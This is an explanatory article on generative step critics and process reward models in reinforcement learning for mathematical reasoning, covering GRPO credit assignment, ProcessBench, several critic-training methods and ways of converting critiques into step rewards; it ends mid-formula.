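# Generative and self-verifying critics as step-level rewards in reinforcement learning for reasoning

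## What is a generative step critic, and what problem does it address?

A generative step critic is a language model that reads a worked solution step by step, writes out its reasoning about whether each step is correct, and then gives a judgement such as "correct" or "incorrect". Researchers have built such critics mainly for mathematics, and use them to pick the best of several candidate solutions, guide a search, or supply rewards for training a language model by reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task, receives a reward (a number that rates the attempt), and becomes more likely to produce attempts that rated well.

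In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), the model being trained, called the policy, writes several complete solutions, or rollouts, to each problem. A program compares each final answer with the known one and gives a reward of 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. This is called an outcome reward because it depends only on the final answer. RLVR needs no human graders and no second model that might misjudge, but its reward gives no information about the individual parts of a solution.

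### One reward for a whole solution

A widely used algorithm for this kind of training, Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on a mathematics model from the company DeepSeek. The older standard, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), trains a second network next to the policy to predict how well a solution will turn out from each token onwards. (A token is a word or a piece of one, the unit in which a language model writes.) The reinforcement learning literature calls that value network a "critic", but it writes no critiques and has little in common with a generative critic. It takes up a lot of memory, and it is hard to make accurate at every token when the reward arrives only at the last one. GRPO drops it and compares each solution with the others sampled for the same problem:

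advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ standard deviation of the group's rewards

If two of four solutions are right, the rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0. The mean and standard deviation are both 0.5, so each right solution has an advantage of (1 − 0.5) ÷ 0.5 = +1 and each wrong one has −1. GRPO then assigns each solution's advantage to every token in it. A positive advantage makes a token more likely in the same context, and a negative one makes it less likely.

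If all four solutions earn the same reward, every advantage is zero and the policy learns nothing from the group. If only one is right, its advantage is 1.73 and the others have −0.58, so a rare success counts for more. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes this as a bias towards questions that the policy nearly always or almost never gets right. The figures also depend on how the standard deviation is computed, as *OR Else* (2026) points out for GRPO in general. The sample standard deviation divides by three instead of four, which turns 1.73 into 1.5. In all these cases, every token in a solution still gets the same advantage. Recent work such as *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) still writes the formula in the same form, with rewards of 0 and 1.

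Now suppose the problem is 16/64 + 1/2, whose answer is 3/4, and the group of four includes these two solutions:

| | Solution A | Solution B |
|---|---|---|
| Step 1 | Cancel the 6 above and below: 16/64 = 1/4 (invalid) | Divide above and below by 16: 16/64 = 1/4 (valid) |
| Step 2 | 1/2 = 2/4 (valid) | 1/2 = 2/4 (valid) |
| Step 3 | 1/4 + 2/4 = 3/4 (valid) | 1/4 + 2/4 = 3/8 (invalid) |
| Outcome reward | 1 | 0 |
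| Advantage of every token | +1 | −1 |

Cancelling the 6s works for 16/64 by coincidence and fails for almost every other fraction. GRPO still makes this step more likely and the valid reduction in Solution B less likely. The second step is identical in both solutions but receives +1 in one and −1 in the other.

The credit assignment problem is deciding which parts of a solution deserve the reward or the blame. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) traces this problem to the sparse reward, which is zero at every token except the last.

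More sampling can correct the misplaced blame in Solution B, but not the misplaced credit in Solution A. The valid reduction in Solution B also appears in solutions that succeed, and over many groups the credit it earns there should outweigh the blame, though this wastes computation. In Solution A, more samples only reinforce the bad step as long as it keeps producing right answers on the training problems. A step critic might therefore speed up learning, or it might correct errors that answer checking never catches, and evidence for one of these benefits is not evidence for the other.

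Cases like Solution A are common on hard problems. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), annotators with doctoral-level expertise in mathematics checked solutions written by twelve open models. Among the solutions with a correct final answer, they found a wrong step in 3.5% on GSM8K (grade-school problems), 18.8% on MATH (competition problems), 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH (both olympiad-level). They counted missing justifications as errors, as well as miscalculations, so the 51.8% is not a rate of lucky guesses. The solutions come from models of 2024 or earlier, and current models may do better. The rise with difficulty is more reliable, since it held for every model that wrote solutions for the benchmark.

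### Steps, rationales and verdicts

A step is a segment of a solution that a critic judges as a unit. The boundaries between steps are less obvious than the table above suggests. Many systems split solutions at blank lines, but Xiong, Zhao and colleagues (2025) show in *StepWiser* that this can separate a sentence such as "for the second term, we have" from the equation it introduces, leaving two steps that aren't worth judging alone. They trained the policy to mark its own segments, each with a single purpose. Zheng and colleagues had a language model reinsert the breaks in sensible places before their annotators began.

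A process reward model (PRM) scores the individual steps of a solution. In *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out that the score can estimate either a step's value, meaning its contribution towards a right final answer, or its correctness, meaning whether the step itself is sound. The first step of Solution A has high value, because 1/4 is the right number and most continuations from it will reach 3/4, but its mathematics is wrong. A PRM that has learned to estimate value would reward this step, so it would not help with the kind of error that answer checking already misses.

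PRMs also differ in how they produce a score. A discriminative PRM outputs the score directly. *A Survey of Process Reward Models* (Zheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) writes this score as r = σ(f(x, s)), where x is the problem, s is the solution up to and including the step being scored, and σ maps the output of the network f to a value between 0 and 1. A generative PRM first writes a text z about the step, called the rationale, and then computes the reward as r = h(x, s, z). The rationale ends with a judgement, such as "correct" or "incorrect", called the verdict.

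Papers use the word "generative" inconsistently. *Uncertainty-Aware Step-wise Verification with Generative Reward Models* (2025) applies it to a model that emits one special token per step, because the model learns by predicting the next token. Xiong and colleagues class the same design as discriminative because it offers no reasoning. Their stricter definition, under which a generative critic always writes a rationale, is more useful to a reader who wants to know what the critic does. *ScalePRM* (2025) compares three possible formats: a single yes or no for the whole solution, a verdict on each step with no rationale, and a rationale followed by a verdict on each step.

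*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of what the rationale can add. Tim cancels a $60 cable package and takes Netflix at $10 a month plus two other services that cost $10 each, with 20% off those two for bundling them. The solution charges for only one of the bundled services, so it arrives at $18 a month and a saving of $42. The bundle actually costs $16, so the correct saving is $34. A discriminative model gave this solution a score of 0.999. The generative model calculated the bundle price as $16 instead of the solution's $8, marked the step incorrect and then gave a score of 0.0015.

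A second example in the same paper is less clear-cut. A solution makes an arithmetic error in a line's equation, and the discriminative model gave it a score of 0.827, while the generative model gave it 0.438. The generative score is an average over many sampled rationales, 32 by default, so a value near one half means the rationales disagreed or were unsure. The researchers picked both examples as showcases, so they are more useful for explaining the mechanism than for measuring how well it works.

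### From human labels to written critiques

People provided the first large set of step judgements. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) asked people to mark each step of model-written solutions as positive, negative or neutral. Their dataset, PRM800K, holds 800,000 labels on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The PRM they trained on it was discriminative and predicted a single token after each step. They used it to choose among many solutions from a fixed model and deliberately left reinforcement learning for later work. The chosen solutions were correct for 78.2% of a held-out set of MATH problems.

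Human labels of this kind are expensive. *Math-Shepherd* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) replaced them with Monte Carlo labels, which rate a step by how often continuations sampled from it reach the right answer. These labels estimate a step's value rather than its correctness. The paper also used the PRM in reinforcement learning, running PPO with a reward at the end of every step, so step rewards were used in training before generative step critics were introduced.

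Written rationales were first used to judge whole solutions. Zhang and colleagues trained a language model to write a critique and then answer "Yes" or "No" to whether the final answer was correct. Like Lightman and colleagues, they used the result to rank solutions. Choosing among solutions to GSM8K problems with this model raised the share solved from 73% to 93.4%.

At the end of 2024, Zheng and colleagues compared open PRMs, including Math-Shepherd, with general language models that they had only prompted to critique each step. The prompted models did better outside GSM8K and MATH. Part of this gap probably comes from the open PRMs' poor training labels rather than from the written critiques, since a discriminative PRM that the same researchers trained on PRM800K's human labels also beat the open PRMs.

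Generative critics that judge individual steps followed in 2025. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned reasoning models on 1,000 critiques whose step verdicts agreed with human labels. In one example from the paper, the model checks a solution about the surface area of a box with a small cube cut from its corner. It recomputes the original area and accepts the first step. It accepts the second after reasoning about the faces to check whether removing the cube takes away as much surface as it exposes. Xiong and colleagues instead trained their judge by reinforcement learning, with a reward for each verdict that matched a Monte Carlo label. They contrast this with the approach of Zha and colleagues (2025), whose model comments on every step but learns only from whether its final verdict was right.

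Khalifa and colleagues tested their critic on ranking and search, and Xiong and colleagues also used theirs to select training data. Rewarding a policy directly is harder because every update pushes the policy towards whatever the critic scores highly, whereas a model stays the same when its solutions are only ranked. Liu and colleagues judge the advantage of PRMs over outcome rewards to be less clear in reinforcement learning than in ranking and search.

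### The ProcessBench score

Most comparisons of step critics use the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues built from their annotated solutions. For each of its 3,400 cases, the critic must either name the earliest wrong step or declare every step correct. For Solution B above, the only correct answer would be "step 3". The benchmark doesn't score steps after the first error, because they may follow validly from a wrong number, and annotators then have no clear way to label them right or wrong.

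The score is the harmonic mean of two accuracies, one on flawed solutions and one on correct ones. Suppose a critic passes 80% of the correct solutions and finds the first error in 50% of the flawed ones. Its score is 2 × 80 × 50 ÷ (80 + 50) = 61.5, below the ordinary average of 65. The harmonic mean is low when either accuracy is low, so a critic that approves everything, with accuracies of 100% and 0%, scores zero. Papers usually report the score as "F1". *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) still uses this definition, and treats the first step with a probability of correctness below 0.5 as the located error.

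The benchmark does not fully test whether a critic can serve as a source of rewards. Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions during annotation, mostly because no three of up to five experts agreed on a label, so the benchmark lacks the cases that are hardest to judge. A training scheme that rewards every step also depends on the critic's verdicts on steps after the first error, which the benchmark's score does not measure.

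### Where the critic comes from

Reinforcement learning with step rewards uses critics in three arrangements. In the simplest, as in Math-Shepherd, the critic is a separate model trained beforehand and then frozen. A given solution therefore earns much the same reward throughout training. But the policy changes, and Pan and colleagues note that its solutions move steadily away from those the reward model was trained on, so the reward model has to extrapolate.

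The critic can instead learn alongside the policy. In an early version of this approach, *DeepSeekMath* periodically built new training data from the policy's latest solutions, mixed in 10% of older data, and continued to train its discriminative reward model before returning to the policy. This keeps the critic's training data close to the solutions it has to judge, but the meaning of its reward can shift during training.

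The policy can also critique the steps of its own solution, which is called self-verification. This needs no second model, and progress in solving may carry over to judging, but the same gaps in knowledge can affect both. A policy that simplifies fractions by cancelling digits may well accept that mistake when it checks its work. On 16/64 + 1/2, checking the final answer would not catch the mistake either, because cancelling the 6s happens to give the correct value of 1/4.

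## How is a model trained to judge a step by reasoning about it?

A prompted language model can judge steps without special training, but the results are erratic. Khalifa and colleagues prompted open reasoning models, which write a long text before they answer, to check solutions. Changing a few words of the prompt could move the score by three or four points. Many outputs contained no usable verdict because the model started solving the problem from scratch or repeated itself until it ran out of tokens. Most of one model's correct judgements took fewer than 3,000 tokens, while many of its incorrect ones took 7,000 or 8,000.

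Training can make a critic more dependable, but it needs a way to tell good rationales from bad ones. Human datasets such as PRM800K label each step but don't include the reasoning behind the label. Researchers therefore have a model write many rationales and sort them by whether their verdicts agree with human labels, the success of rollouts, the majority view of other critiques, or the correctness of the final answer. These comparisons don't check the reasoning itself, so a rationale that reaches the right verdict for a bad reason still counts as good. With only two possible verdicts, even a guess is often right.

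### Imitating rationales that reached the right verdict

The most direct way to use the sorted rationales is supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce example texts token by token. She, Liu and colleagues (2025) did this in *R-PRM*, using the human labels of PRM800K. They had Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion parameters (70B), write four analyses of each labelled step. Each analysis covers the earlier steps, the new step's aim, the source of its numbers, its consistency with the earlier steps, and its calculation. It ends with a verdict of "yes" or "no". They kept the roughly 289,000 analyses whose verdict matched the human label and fine-tuned a 7B mathematics model on them.

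The resulting critic scored 65.2 on ProcessBench, while a discriminative PRM of the same size, trained on PRM800K without analyses, averaged 56.5. Part of the gap may come from sampling, since She and colleagues averaged ten analyses per step. The critic also outscored Llama 3.3, which generated the critic's training data and scored 58.0 when prompted to do the same task.

She and colleagues then made use of the analyses with wrong verdicts as well. They paired an analysis Y⁺ that matched the human label with an analysis Y⁻ of the same step that did not, and trained the critic by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which minimises

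loss = −log σ( β log [π(Y⁺) ÷ π₀(Y⁺)] − β log [π(Y⁻) ÷ π₀(Y⁻)] )

Here π is the probability the critic now gives an analysis, π₀ is the probability it gave before this stage, β is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. The loss falls as the matching analysis gains probability relative to the other.

This raised the score to 70.4 but made the critic stricter. On OlympiadBench, its accuracy on flawed solutions rose from 48.6% to 60.2%, while its accuracy on correct ones fell from 77.3% to 67.8%. This trade raises the ProcessBench score because the score is the harmonic mean of the two accuracies, which depends more on the lower one. In reinforcement learning, the critic would find fault with about a third of the correct solutions to problems of that difficulty.

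Khalifa and colleagues trained their critic, ThinkPRM, on 1,000 rationales covering only about 8,000 step labels. QwQ-32B-Preview, a reasoning model, wrote the rationales while checking solutions from PRM800K. Each rationale had to give a readable verdict on every step, match all the human labels, and stay under a length limit. The researchers also trained discriminative PRMs on the full dataset of about 712,000 labels. ThinkPRM used about 1% as many labels and scored up to eight points higher on ProcessBench.

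A small number of examples can be enough because the starting model can already reason about mathematics. Much of the training probably teaches it to finish its check and state a verdict. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, gained more than 70 points on the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, so it must have started below 30. Invalid outputs also became much rarer in every model except QwQ.

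Requiring a match with every human label was important. Khalifa and colleagues also tried a looser filter, which kept a rationale if its verdict on the last step agreed with whether the final answer was right. A critic that guesses at random would pass this filter half the time, but it would match eight step labels in a row only once in 256 attempts on average. The strict filter is weaker on solutions with no errors, since a rationale that approves every step will pass. The looser filter kept 128,000 rationales and the strict filter kept 65,000, yet the 1.5B critic trained on the smaller set was clearly better at guiding a search for solutions.

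*GenPRM* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) includes in the rationale a test that does not depend on the critic's own reading of the step. For each step, QwQ-32B wrote an analysis and a short Python program to check it. The researchers ran the program and returned the output to the model before it stated its verdict, so the model could correct its analysis if the output contradicted it. The trained critic also writes and runs programs when it judges new solutions.

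Code is better at catching wrong numbers than invalid methods. In Solution B of the fraction example, a program that adds 1/4 and 2/4 prints 0.75, which shows that the claimed 3/8 is wrong. In Solution A, a program that divides 16 by 64 prints 0.25, which matches the result of cancelling the 6s, so the check misses the invalid cancellation.

Zhao and colleagues took their labels from rollouts instead of people. They sampled 32 to 128 continuations, with more for harder problems, to estimate the success rate before and after each step, and labelled the step correct if the rate after it was at least 80% of the rate before it. They then had a language model judge the same steps and discarded every solution where the two sets of labels disagreed on any step. This removed about 51% of the candidates and left 23,000 training examples, all from the MATH training set. On ProcessBench, the 7B critic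 trained on these examples beat every earlier PRM with fewer than 72 billion parameters.

### Reinforcement learning on Monte Carlo labels

A critic trained by imitation learns from a fixed set of texts. Xiong and colleagues found that the training loss on such a set soon stopped falling, and took this as a sign that imitation would not scale. In StepWiser, the critic instead writes new rationales throughout training.

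They first taught the policy to mark its own chunks. They sampled 16 solutions to each of 20,000 problems and kept up to four correct ones per problem. A 70B model then divided each solution into chunks, following written rules that a chunk should have one purpose, that its lines should follow on from each other, and that a new chunk should begin when the work enters a new phase. They kept only the divisions that reproduced the original text exactly and fine-tuned the policy on them. A typical solution by the 7B policy fell from 9.9 steps when split at blank lines to 6.8 steps, with no change in accuracy on a set of 500 MATH problems.

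Next, they chose 40,000 problems that the policy solved only some of the time. The policy wrote 16 continuations from the end of every chunk in its solutions. If 8 of the 16 reached the right answer, the estimated success rate after that chunk was 50%.

Xiong and colleagues compared three rules for turning these rates into labels. Q is the success rate after the chunk, and Q₀ is the rate before it. The effective-reward rule also uses B = 1 − (1 − Q)⁴, the chance that at least one of four attempts succeeds, and B₀, the same quantity before the chunk. The table applies the rules to two chunks that lower the policy's success rate.

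| Rule | The chunk passes if | From 50% to 30% | From 50% to 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | Q > 0 | 0.30: passes | 0.20: passes |
| Ratio, threshold 0.8 | Q ÷ Q₀ > 0.8 | 0.60: fails | 0.40: fails |
| Effective reward, weight 0.8 | Q + 0.8 × (B − B₀) > 0 | 0.16: passes | −0.08: fails |

The absolute rule passes any chunk from which the policy ever succeeds, even one that greatly lowers its success rate. The ratio rule fails a chunk if the success rate after it, divided by the rate before it, is below a threshold. The researchers set this threshold at 0.8 for the 1.5B model and 0.7 for the 7B model, and the chunk that lowers the rate from 50% to 30% fails at either value. The effective-reward rule is more lenient and gives some credit for the policy's remaining chance of success.

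The stricter ratio rule gives more information about each step than the absolute rule, but it is also more sensitive to chance. Suppose the true success rate is 50% both before and after a chunk, so the chunk does no harm. With 16 independent continuations for each estimate, the measured ratio would still be 0.8 or below about 28% of the time, and the chunk would fail. Under the absolute rule, it would fail only if all 16 continuations went wrong, which has a probability of 1 in 65,536.

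The last stage trains the judge, which reads the problem, the solution so far and the new chunk, writes an analysis, and ends with "Positive" or "Negative". The reward is 1 if the verdict matches the label and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares the rewards of four judgements of the same chunk and gives every token in a judgement the same advantage. The reward depends only on the verdict, but training also makes analyses that tend to end in correct verdicts more likely.

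This training can fail in two ways. First, the judge learns nothing when its four judgements agree, and the 7B judge's verdicts became so uniform that it stopped improving after about 200 updates. To help rarer verdicts become more common again, Xiong and colleagues raised GRPO's limit on how much one update can increase a token's probability. Second, the judge can learn to approve nearly everything. Under the absolute rule, 70.2% of the 1.5B policy's chunks had positive labels, so a judge that always answered "Positive" would earn an average reward of about 0.7. To prevent this, the researchers discarded positive examples until the two labels were equally common.

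With effective-reward labels, the 7B judge scored 61.9 on ProcessBench, against 39.7 for a discriminative model trained on the same labels. The two models differ in two respects, since the discriminative one neither wrote an analysis nor learned by reinforcement learning. A set of experiments with ratio labels separates these effects:

| 7B judge, ratio labels | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|
| Discriminative, supervised | 35.7 |
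| Reinforcement learning, verdict only | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, written analysis, unbalanced data | 47.9 |
| Reinforcement learning, written analysis, balanced data | 60.5 |

Reinforcement learning and written reasoning each account for about half of the gain. The two middle scores are equal by coincidence. The judge was worse on both correct and flawed solutions without written reasoning. Without balanced data, it accepted more correct solutions but missed many more errors.

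Written reasoning did much less for the smaller 1.5B judge, which scored 34.3 without it and 36.2 with it. Xiong and colleagues suggest that the analysis draws on reasoning ability that only the larger model has. Self-segmentation helped the 1.5B judge more, raising its score with ratio labels from 31.0 to 36.2. It made almost no difference to discriminative models trained without reinforcement learning.

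The effect of the label rule also depended on model size. On ProcessBench, the 7B model scored 53.8 with the absolute rule, 60.5 with the ratio rule and 61.9 with the effective-reward rule. The 1.5B model scored 36.1, 36.2 and 34.8, so its results do not show the general advantage that Xiong and colleagues claim for the relative rules.

Their case against imitation is weaker than their case for written reasoning. A 1.5B judge that imitated filtered rationales scored 23.1, below the discriminative model's 24.1. But She et al. reached 65.2 by imitation alone, using human labels and a 7B model specialised in mathematics. Imitation may fail mainly when the model is weak or the labels are noisy.

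### Whether the policy can recover and whether the step is valid

A Monte Carlo label records whether a particular model can still succeed after a step, not whether the step is valid, so it can disagree with a human label in either direction.

Suppose x + 1/x = 3 and the task is to find x² + 1/x², which is 7. One solution starts by multiplying through by x and solving the resulting quadratic, which gives x = (3 + √5)/2 as one root. The step is valid, and adding the squares of this number and its reciprocal gives 7. But a small model may easily make a mistake with the square roots. If it succeeds in 80% of attempts from the start and in 40% after this step, the ratio is 0.5 and the step fails, although a human annotator would pass it.

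Conversely, the step in Solution A that cancels the 6s passes under all three of StepWiser's rules, but a human annotator would mark it wrong.

The Monte Carlo label also depends on which model writes the continuations. Xiong and colleagues used the policy. Zhao and colleagues used a specialised mathematics model to continue solutions written by a general model, so their labels show whether the specialist could still reach the correct answer from each step. Their filter compared these labels with a language model's direct judgement of each step, which is closer to a label of validity. The two disagreed on at least one step in about half of the candidate solutions. Sampling noise and the judge's mistakes account for some of this disagreement, but its frequency suggests that the difference between a valid step and one from which the correct answer is still reachable matters in practice.

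StepWiser mixes the two notions by prompting the judge to look for explicit errors but rewarding it based on rollouts. In the quadratic example, the judge would get a reward of 0 for correctly finding no error and 1 for inventing one. Still, the judge's scores on ProcessBench, which uses human labels, show that rollouts are a usable guide to validity on average.

Each kind of label suits a different purpose. If a policy tends to make mistakes with square roots, a critic trained on rollout labels might help it solve more problems by steering it towards squaring both sides of x + 1/x = 3. Removing invalid steps that happen to lead to right answers requires validity labels, which must come from a source other than rollouts.

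### Labels from agreement among critiques

*ScalePRM* describes a way to estimate whether each step is valid without human labels or known answers. A 14B model writes eight solutions to each of 8,000 problems. A 32B model then writes 16 separate verifications of each solution, with a verdict on every step. The majority verdict on a step becomes its label, so if 12 of the 16 verifications mark step 3 as wrong, step 3 is labeled "incorrect".

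A training example needs a rationale as well as labels, so the researchers randomly pick one verification whose verdicts match the majority on every step. After filtering, about 63,000 of the 64,000 solutions remain. The researchers then train the 14B model on these examples with supervised fine-tuning.

The researchers trained one version to give verdicts alone and another to write a rationale before each verdict. They compared the majority method with a single verification per solution, and with a method that showed the verifier the correct final answer:

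| Training labels | Verdicts only | Rationales and verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| Single verification | 63.9 | 59.8 |
| Verifier sees the correct answer | 66.4 | 63.2 |
| Step-level majority of 16 | 67.5 | 65.7 |

A majority vote over 16 verifications made without the answer beats a verifier that has it. The researchers' explanation is that the answer biases the verifier's judgments of the steps, so it accepts flawed steps when a solution ends correctly and rejects sound ones when it ends wrongly. The margin for the verdict-only model is just 1.1 points, so the safer conclusion is that the majority method can match known answers, not that it is better.

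The researchers also labelled 788 steps themselves without seeing the synthetic labels. A single verification matched their labels on 76% of the steps, and a majority vote of 16 verifications matched on 89%. If the verifier's errors were independent and equally likely on every step, the majority would be right about 98% of the time. The shortfall suggests that the verifier makes some of the same mistakes on every attempt, which more votes cannot correct.

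In all three rows, the version that writes rationales scored lower than the version that gives only verdicts, whereas written reasoning helped in StepWiser. The *ScalePRM* critic imitates rationales, while StepWiser's judge learns by reinforcement which rationales lead to correct verdicts. The starting models and labels also differ, so the two results don't isolate the cause. Despite its lower benchmark scores, the rationale-writing version trained the better policy when used as a source of rewards.

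### Rewarding only the final verdict

Checking whether a final answer is right takes much less work than labelling steps. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (Fan, Cong et al., 2026) introduces TIPS, a method that trains a step critic without step labels. The critic reads a solution, writes a rationale, gives a verdict on every step, and finally predicts whether the solution is right. Its reward is 1 if that prediction is correct and 0 otherwise. GRPO then applies the resulting advantage to every token, including those in the step verdicts.

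A critic rewarded for predicting the outcome can learn to judge steps accurately, because finding the error is often the best way to predict the outcome. Fan and colleagues give the example of a solution that evaluates 0 raised to a huge power as 1, based on the rule that a positive number to the power of 0 is 1. A critic that checks this step carefully will find that the base and exponent are swapped and predict that the answer is wrong, while one that skims may accept the familiar rule and predict that the answer is right. The careful rationale earns the higher reward, so training makes careful checking more common.

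The paper supports this intuition with a lower bound from information theory:

I(Z; Y | R) ≥ H(D | R) − H(error) − H(D | Y, R)

The left side is the information, in bits, that the rationale Z carries about the true step labels Y beyond R, where R is what the critic has worked out before it starts to write. On the right, H(D | R) is the uncertainty about the outcome D given R. H(error) is the entropy of the critic's error rate, which is low when its predictions are reliable. H(D | Y, R) is the uncertainty about the outcome that would remain if all the true step labels were also known.

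Suppose a solution is equally likely to be right or wrong before the critic evaluates it, which is 1 bit of uncertainty. If the critic's final verdict is wrong 10% of the time, the second term is 0.47 bits. If the step labels leave only 0.1 bits of uncertainty about the outcome, the rationale must carry at least 1 − 0.47 − 0.1 = 0.43 bits of information about the steps.

The bound does not guarantee that the critic can locate an error. A rationale that showed only that there was a mistake somewhere would carry information about the step labels, so it could satisfy the inequality. Experiments are needed to test whether the critic finds the right step.

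Fan and colleagues used the method to train two versions of a 4B model on 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. On ProcessBench, the ordinary version's score rose from 63.8 to 77.7, and the score of a version built for long reasoning rose from 60.3 to 85.2. The ordinary version's improvement depended on the written rationale, as it gained only 0.7 points when it had to give its labels directly.

The formula also suggests that the method should fail when the critic can guess the outcome without checking the steps, because training then does little to reward checking them. This seems to have happened with the general-purpose model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Its outcome predictions improved quickly, but its ProcessBench score peaked early and then fell. A version of the same model first trained on a stronger reasoning model's rationales did not have this problem. Fan and colleagues suggest stopping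 training when outcome accuracy levels off and the critic's outputs get shorter, a rule that needs no step labels.

The method should also work less well where steps and outcomes are only loosely connected. The researchers tested it on agents, models that carry out tasks with tools, which can fail because they left out a necessary action. The share of attempts in which the critic found the first error rose by 2.5 to 5.4 percentage points on average, less than in mathematics. In mathematics, too, a flawed solution can reach the right answer by luck. Solution A does so despite its invalid cancelling, so a critic that spots the error and predicts a wrong answer receives a reward of 0, while one that overlooks it and predicts a right answer receives 1.

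These results seem to conflict with earlier ones. Khalifa and colleagues got a much worse critic when they filtered rationales by outcome, and Xiong and colleagues' judge scored 61.9 against 43.9 for the outcome-trained model of Zha and colleagues. The starting models explain at least some of the difference:

| Critic | Starting model | Source of labels | ProcessBench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Khalifa and colleagues | 14B reasoning model | Human | 59.1 |
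| She and colleagues | 7B mathematics model | Human | 70.4 |
| Zhao and colleagues | 32B reasoning model | Rollouts and a language model | 77.6 |
| Xiong and colleagues | 7B general model | Rollouts | 61.9 |
| *ScalePRM*, with rationales | 14B general model | Majority of critiques | 65.7 |
| Fan and colleagues | 4B reasoning model | Outcomes | 85.2 |

The figures for ThinkPRM and GenPRM come from Fan and colleagues. In their comparison, ThinkPRM scores only 53.9 and 52.9 on the two hardest parts of the benchmark, whereas Khalifa and colleagues' own results imply a score above 70 for a much smaller version. The two groups must have scored the model differently.

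The table cannot show which labels are best, because the starting model changes along with them. Fan and colleagues trained a critic on Monte Carlo labels from the same ordinary 4B model, and it scored 61.7 against 77.7 for TIPS, but that critic was discriminative. The filtering experiment by Khalifa and colleagues is the cleanest comparison, since only the filter and the number of rationales it let through changed. Step labels did better in it, but it covers only imitation by a 1.5B model. The missing experiment would use reinforcement learning to train the same capable starting model to write rationales, once with step labels and once with outcome labels.

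### Rewarding critiques that lead to a successful revision

A correct verdict on a solution may be of little help in fixing it. In *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025) reward a critic for the effect of its critique instead of the correctness of its verdict. Their method, CTRL, critiques whole computer programs rather than single steps.

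A second model, which stays fixed, writes a program. The critic describes the program's strengths and weaknesses, suggests changes, and gives a verdict. The fixed model then revises the program using the critique. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the new version passes all the unit tests (automatic checks that compare a program's output with the expected one) and 0 otherwise. GRPO compares the rewards for several critiques of the same program.

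A random critique rarely leads to a successful revision, so the researchers first trained the critic with supervised fine-tuning. They ran each program and gave a model hints based on the result, such as the error message from a failed test. The model used these hints to write a critique, and the critic then learned to write the same critique without them.

On CodeContests, a set of competition problems, the fixed model solved 7.88% at the first attempt. Revision raised this to 8.36%, whether the critiques came from the model itself, with no training as a critic, or from the fine-tuned critic. After the critic was trained with reinforcement learning, one round of critique and revision reached 11.76%, and three rounds reached 15.15%. This training also reduced how often revision broke correct programs. With the fine-tuned critic, revision turned 3.52% of all programs from wrong to right and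 3.03% from right to wrong. After reinforcement learning, the figures were 4.73% and 0.85%.

Avoiding damage to correct programs is especially valuable over many rounds. Xie and colleagues simulated a weak critic that breaks a correct program 30% of the time and repairs a wrong one 15% of the time. If these rates stay constant, the share of correct programs settles at 0.15 ÷ (0.15 + 0.30), or one third. For a strong critic that breaks 10% of correct programs and repairs 30% of wrong ones, the share settles at 0.30 ÷ (0.30 + 0.10), or three quarters.

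Training for usefulness improved the verdicts much less. Xie and colleagues measured how well the critic distinguished passing programs from failing ones, using an F1 score averaged over the two classes. Supervised fine-tuning, in which the critic learned from actual test results, raised the score from 61.19 to 68.55, and reinforcement learning raised it only to 69.10. The reward depends on the revised program and not directly on the verdict, so a critique that supplies a better algorithm can earn the reward even if it misdiagnoses the original fault.

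## How does a written critique become a step reward?

A critic writes text, but a reinforcement learning update requires a number. Researchers convert the text to a number in several ways, and the same critique can produce different rewards depending on the method.

Suppose a critic accepts the invalid first step of Solution A because 16/64 and 1/4 both equal 0.25. The table shows five ways to convert this critique into a step reward, using invented figures.

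| Conversion | What the program reads | Calculation | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parsed verdict | The word "yes" | yes = 1, no = 0 | 1 |
| Token probability | P(yes) = 0.62, P(no) = 0.31 | 0.62 ÷ (0.62 + 0.31) | 0.67 |
| Vote share | Eight critiques, six of them "yes" | 6 ÷ 8 | 0.75 |
| Majority vote | The same eight critiques | More than half say "yes" | 1 |
| Expected grade | Probabilities of 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05 for grades A to D | 0.50 × 1 + 0.30 × 2/3 + 0.15 × 1/3 + 0.05 × 0 | 0.75 |

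The simplest method is parsing. The critic has to put its verdict in a fixed place, such as the boxed "Positive" or "Negative" in StepWiser, and a program reads it and converts it to 1 or 0. This number doesn't show how close the critic came to the opposite verdict.

Token probabilities preserve some of that doubt. Before a language model writes a token, it computes a probability for every token it could write next. In the example, "yes" and "no" have a combined probability of 0.93, and the division leaves out the 0.07 that belongs to other tokens. This can hide the fact that a model is unlikely to give a verdict at all. Probabilities of 0.062 for "yes" and 0.031 for "no" would give the same score of 0.67, although the model would write something other than a verdict more than 90% of the time.

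Grades let a critic give a step partial credit. In *JoyInside-VLM-Agent*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) train a model to control robots and smart toys. Their critic writes a rationale about each step and ends with a grade from A to D. They rescale the probabilities of the four grade tokens to sum to 1, then use these probabilities to average the grade weights in the table. With only two grades, worth 1 and 0, this becomes the formula for "yes" and "no".

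### One rationale or many

The probability a critic gives its verdict depends on the rationale it has just written. After writing that both values equal 0.25, a critic might give "yes" a probability of 0.98, but in another sample it might write that cancelling digits is not a valid operation and give "yes" a probability of 0.03. Each critique looks certain, even though the critic can reach either verdict on this step.

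A better measure of the critic's view is the probability of "yes" across all the rationales it might write:

P(yes | x, s) = Σ P(z | x, s) × P(yes | x, s, z)

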